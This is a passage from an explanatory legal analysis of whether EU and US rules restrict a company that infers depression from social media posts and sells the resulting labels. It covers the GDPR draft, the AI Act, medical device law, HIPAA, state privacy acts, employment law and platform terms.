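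That last exception probably wouldn't cover a depression detector. In the June draft, it applies to sensitive data that end up in a training set by accident, after the developer has tried to filter them out, and it excludes data that the purpose requires. A developer who trains a general chatbot on a huge collection of web pages could qualify, but not one who collects posts to learn what depression looks like.

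The draft also covers pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the name. Such data might not count as personal for a recipient who has no reasonable way of identifying anyone. This wouldn't help the company, because it stores account names. Replacing the names with codes might not help either if the company also passed on the posts, since their text can often be traced to the person who wrote it.

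None of this is law yet. Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that Parliament expects to agree on its position in February 2027, and that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. The privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 proposed amendments on privacy for its *Ranking* (2026) of members of Parliament. The leaked idea could return in the negotiations, but for now the company must follow the existing rules.

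### The AI Act and emotion recognition

The EU's AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems and bans them in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. It defines them as systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, which come from a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as a face or voice. These rules therefore don't appear to cover a program that looks for despair in the text of an employee's posts.

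The words of a post aren't biometric data. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned practices, the rules cover a system that infers emotion from how someone types, because typing rhythm is a behavioural characteristic, but not one that analyses only what they wrote. A company that analysed the voices in people's videos could fall under the rules.

The article containing the ban refers to systems that "infer emotions" without mentioning biometric data, so a lawyer could argue that it also covers text. The guidelines reject that reading, but courts don't have to follow them. It is also debatable whether depression is an emotion, because it involves both sadness, which the Act's explanatory text lists as an emotion, and fatigue, which the text excludes as a physical state.

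The Act could still regulate an employer's use of the detector, because it classes AI systems for selecting job applicants or evaluating workers as high-risk, whatever kind of data they use. Providers of these systems have to manage risks, document the system and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed delaying them. Parliament approved amendments to the Act in June 2026 that keep its main provisions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The company may sell a text-based detector without breaking the emotion recognition ban, but the GDPR still applies to every account it labels.

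### When a detector is a medical device

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or predicting disease in individuals. US law uses a similar test of intended use. Regulators look at advertising and instructions as well as the code, so the same program could be a medical device when a company sells it to clinics to find depressed patients, but not when the company sells it to advertisers to measure an audience's mood.

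In the EU, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally falls into at least class IIa, the second-lowest risk class. An independent body must then assess it before it goes on sale, and the manufacturer needs clinical evidence, which an F1 score on proxy labels would be poor at providing. A national depression index would normally fall outside the rules because it isn't meant to help any particular patient.

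Device law is harder to apply to products that avoid medical language. A company might call its flag a "wellbeing signal" and say it isn't a diagnosis. That could work for a product that suggests going for a walk, but it is less convincing when the stored label is "probably depressed" and the buyer is expected to send the person to a doctor. Device law requires approval for a detector sold for diagnosis or screening, but it probably won't stop a company from selling landlords a list of the people it flags, which is a much more worrying use.

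### Why US health privacy law usually doesn't apply

HIPAA, the US federal health privacy law of 1996, applies to health insurers, clearinghouses that process medical claims, most healthcare providers, and contractors that handle patient data for them. It does not cover a company that collects posts for its own purposes, although many Americans assume it protects all health information. If a hospital hired the company to scan patients' posts and add the results to their records, HIPAA would apply to that work.

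The Common Rule, which covers research on people that many federal agencies conduct or fund, leaves a similar gap. Ethics boards often decide that public posts fall outside the rule because they aren't "private information," which includes what people provide for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect to stay private. The rule also exempts some research using publicly available identifiable information.

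The Common Rule also applies when a researcher "generates" identifiable private information about someone. An ethics board could reasonably decide that this includes a prediction that a named person is depressed, but boards have little reason to do so if they look only at where the data came from. The rule is unlikely to apply to the company, because it doesn't cover privately funded work unless an institution has agreed to apply it.

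The company can therefore make its list without breaking either set of rules, but the Federal Trade Commission can still act against it if it uses unfair or deceptive practices, such as breaking its privacy promises.

### Washington and California

Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, was written for companies that HIPAA doesn't reach. It protects data that identify a consumer's past, present or future physical or mental health. The definition expressly includes health information inferred from other data, including with machine learning, and "collecting" data includes inferring them. A company would therefore need consent to infer that someone in Washington is depressed, unless the inference was necessary for a service the person had requested. It would need a signed authorisation to sell that inference. Consumers can sue under the state's consumer protection law.

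But the Act excludes publicly available information, including information that a company reasonably believes the consumer has lawfully made available to the general public. The company would argue that everything it used was public. A user could answer that they published only tweets and never a diagnosis, and that the Act mentions inferred data because companies can derive health information from harmless facts. The user's argument seems stronger, since the Act protects the depression label, which was never public. A company that wanted to be safe would get the user's consent.

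California's Consumer Privacy Act covers larger businesses and those that trade heavily in personal data. It mostly lets people object afterwards instead of requiring permission first. Under the Act, personal information includes inferences used to build a profile of someone's characteristics, psychological trends or behaviour. In a 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general concluded that a business must disclose such inferences to a consumer who asks for them, even if it drew them from public information.

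The opinion carries weight, but courts don't have to follow it, and the Act, like Washington's, doesn't protect public information. If the attorney general is right, Californians could ask the company for the label, tell the company not to sell it, and limit its use of information about their health. But they would have to know that the company exists. To help with that, California requires companies to register as data brokers if they sell data about people they have no direct relationship with. Since August 2026, brokers have also had to process deletion requests that people make through a single state website.

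### Employers who act on a flag

Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer with 15 or more staff may not reject a qualified applicant because it regards them as having a mental impairment, whether or not they have one. The applicant doesn't have to prove that the supposed illness limits their life. The Act makes an exception for conditions that are both minor and expected to last six months or less, but an employer that knows only that an applicant is "probably depressed" would struggle to show either.

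An employer may break the law by looking at a depression flag, even if it then ignores it. The Americans with Disabilities Act bars employers from asking whether an applicant has a disability before making a job offer. Guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces this rule, also counts asking other people about an employee's disability as a disability-related inquiry. Buying a mental health label from a data company seems similar to asking other people. An employer could argue that it only read public information. That might work if it came across a post by chance, but the argument is weak if it paid for a list of depressed people.

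The company has its own obligations if it sells to employers. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a business that regularly supplies reports about people's character or way of life for hiring decisions can count as a consumer reporting agency. The employer then needs the applicant's written permission to get the report, and must show it to them before rejecting them because of it. Reports containing medical information require more specific consent. The company therefore may not secretly sell its list for hiring, but a rejected applicant who never hears about the list will find it very hard to enforce these rights.

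### What the platforms allow

Platforms impose their own limits by contract and can change them at any time. X's developer rules, as published in 2025, are the clearest. They prohibit developers from inferring a user's health or storing such an inference, and allow aggregate analysis only if it stores no personal data such as usernames. The company's list would break these rules, but a monthly index for a whole country might not. Many user-level detectors in academic papers would also be hard to run within them.

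Reddit's 2025 developer rules prohibit using its data to infer sensitive characteristics such as health, and require permission for commercial use. Meta's platform terms focus more on how developers use data. They prohibit using it for surveillance, for discrimination based on a medical condition or disability, and for deciding who is eligible for a job, insurance or credit. Selling an employer a list of users who appear depressed would clearly break Meta's terms. Making the list is less clearly covered, although Meta also restricts automated collection.

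These terms bind developers but not the platforms themselves, so Meta can scan posts for suicide risk while restricting what others do. But the EU's Digital Services Act bars platforms from targeting adverts using profiles based on health data.

It is less certain that the terms bind a company that never signs up. In January 2024, in a case between Meta and Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data, a US federal judge ruled that Meta's terms did not prohibit collecting public data while logged out. Other platforms word their terms differently, so the ruling doesn't settle the matter for X or Reddit. A company that uses an official data service must follow the rules it accepted, and the platform can cut off its access. A company that scrapes without an account may not be bound by the terms, but the GDPR and Washington's Act apply however it got the posts.
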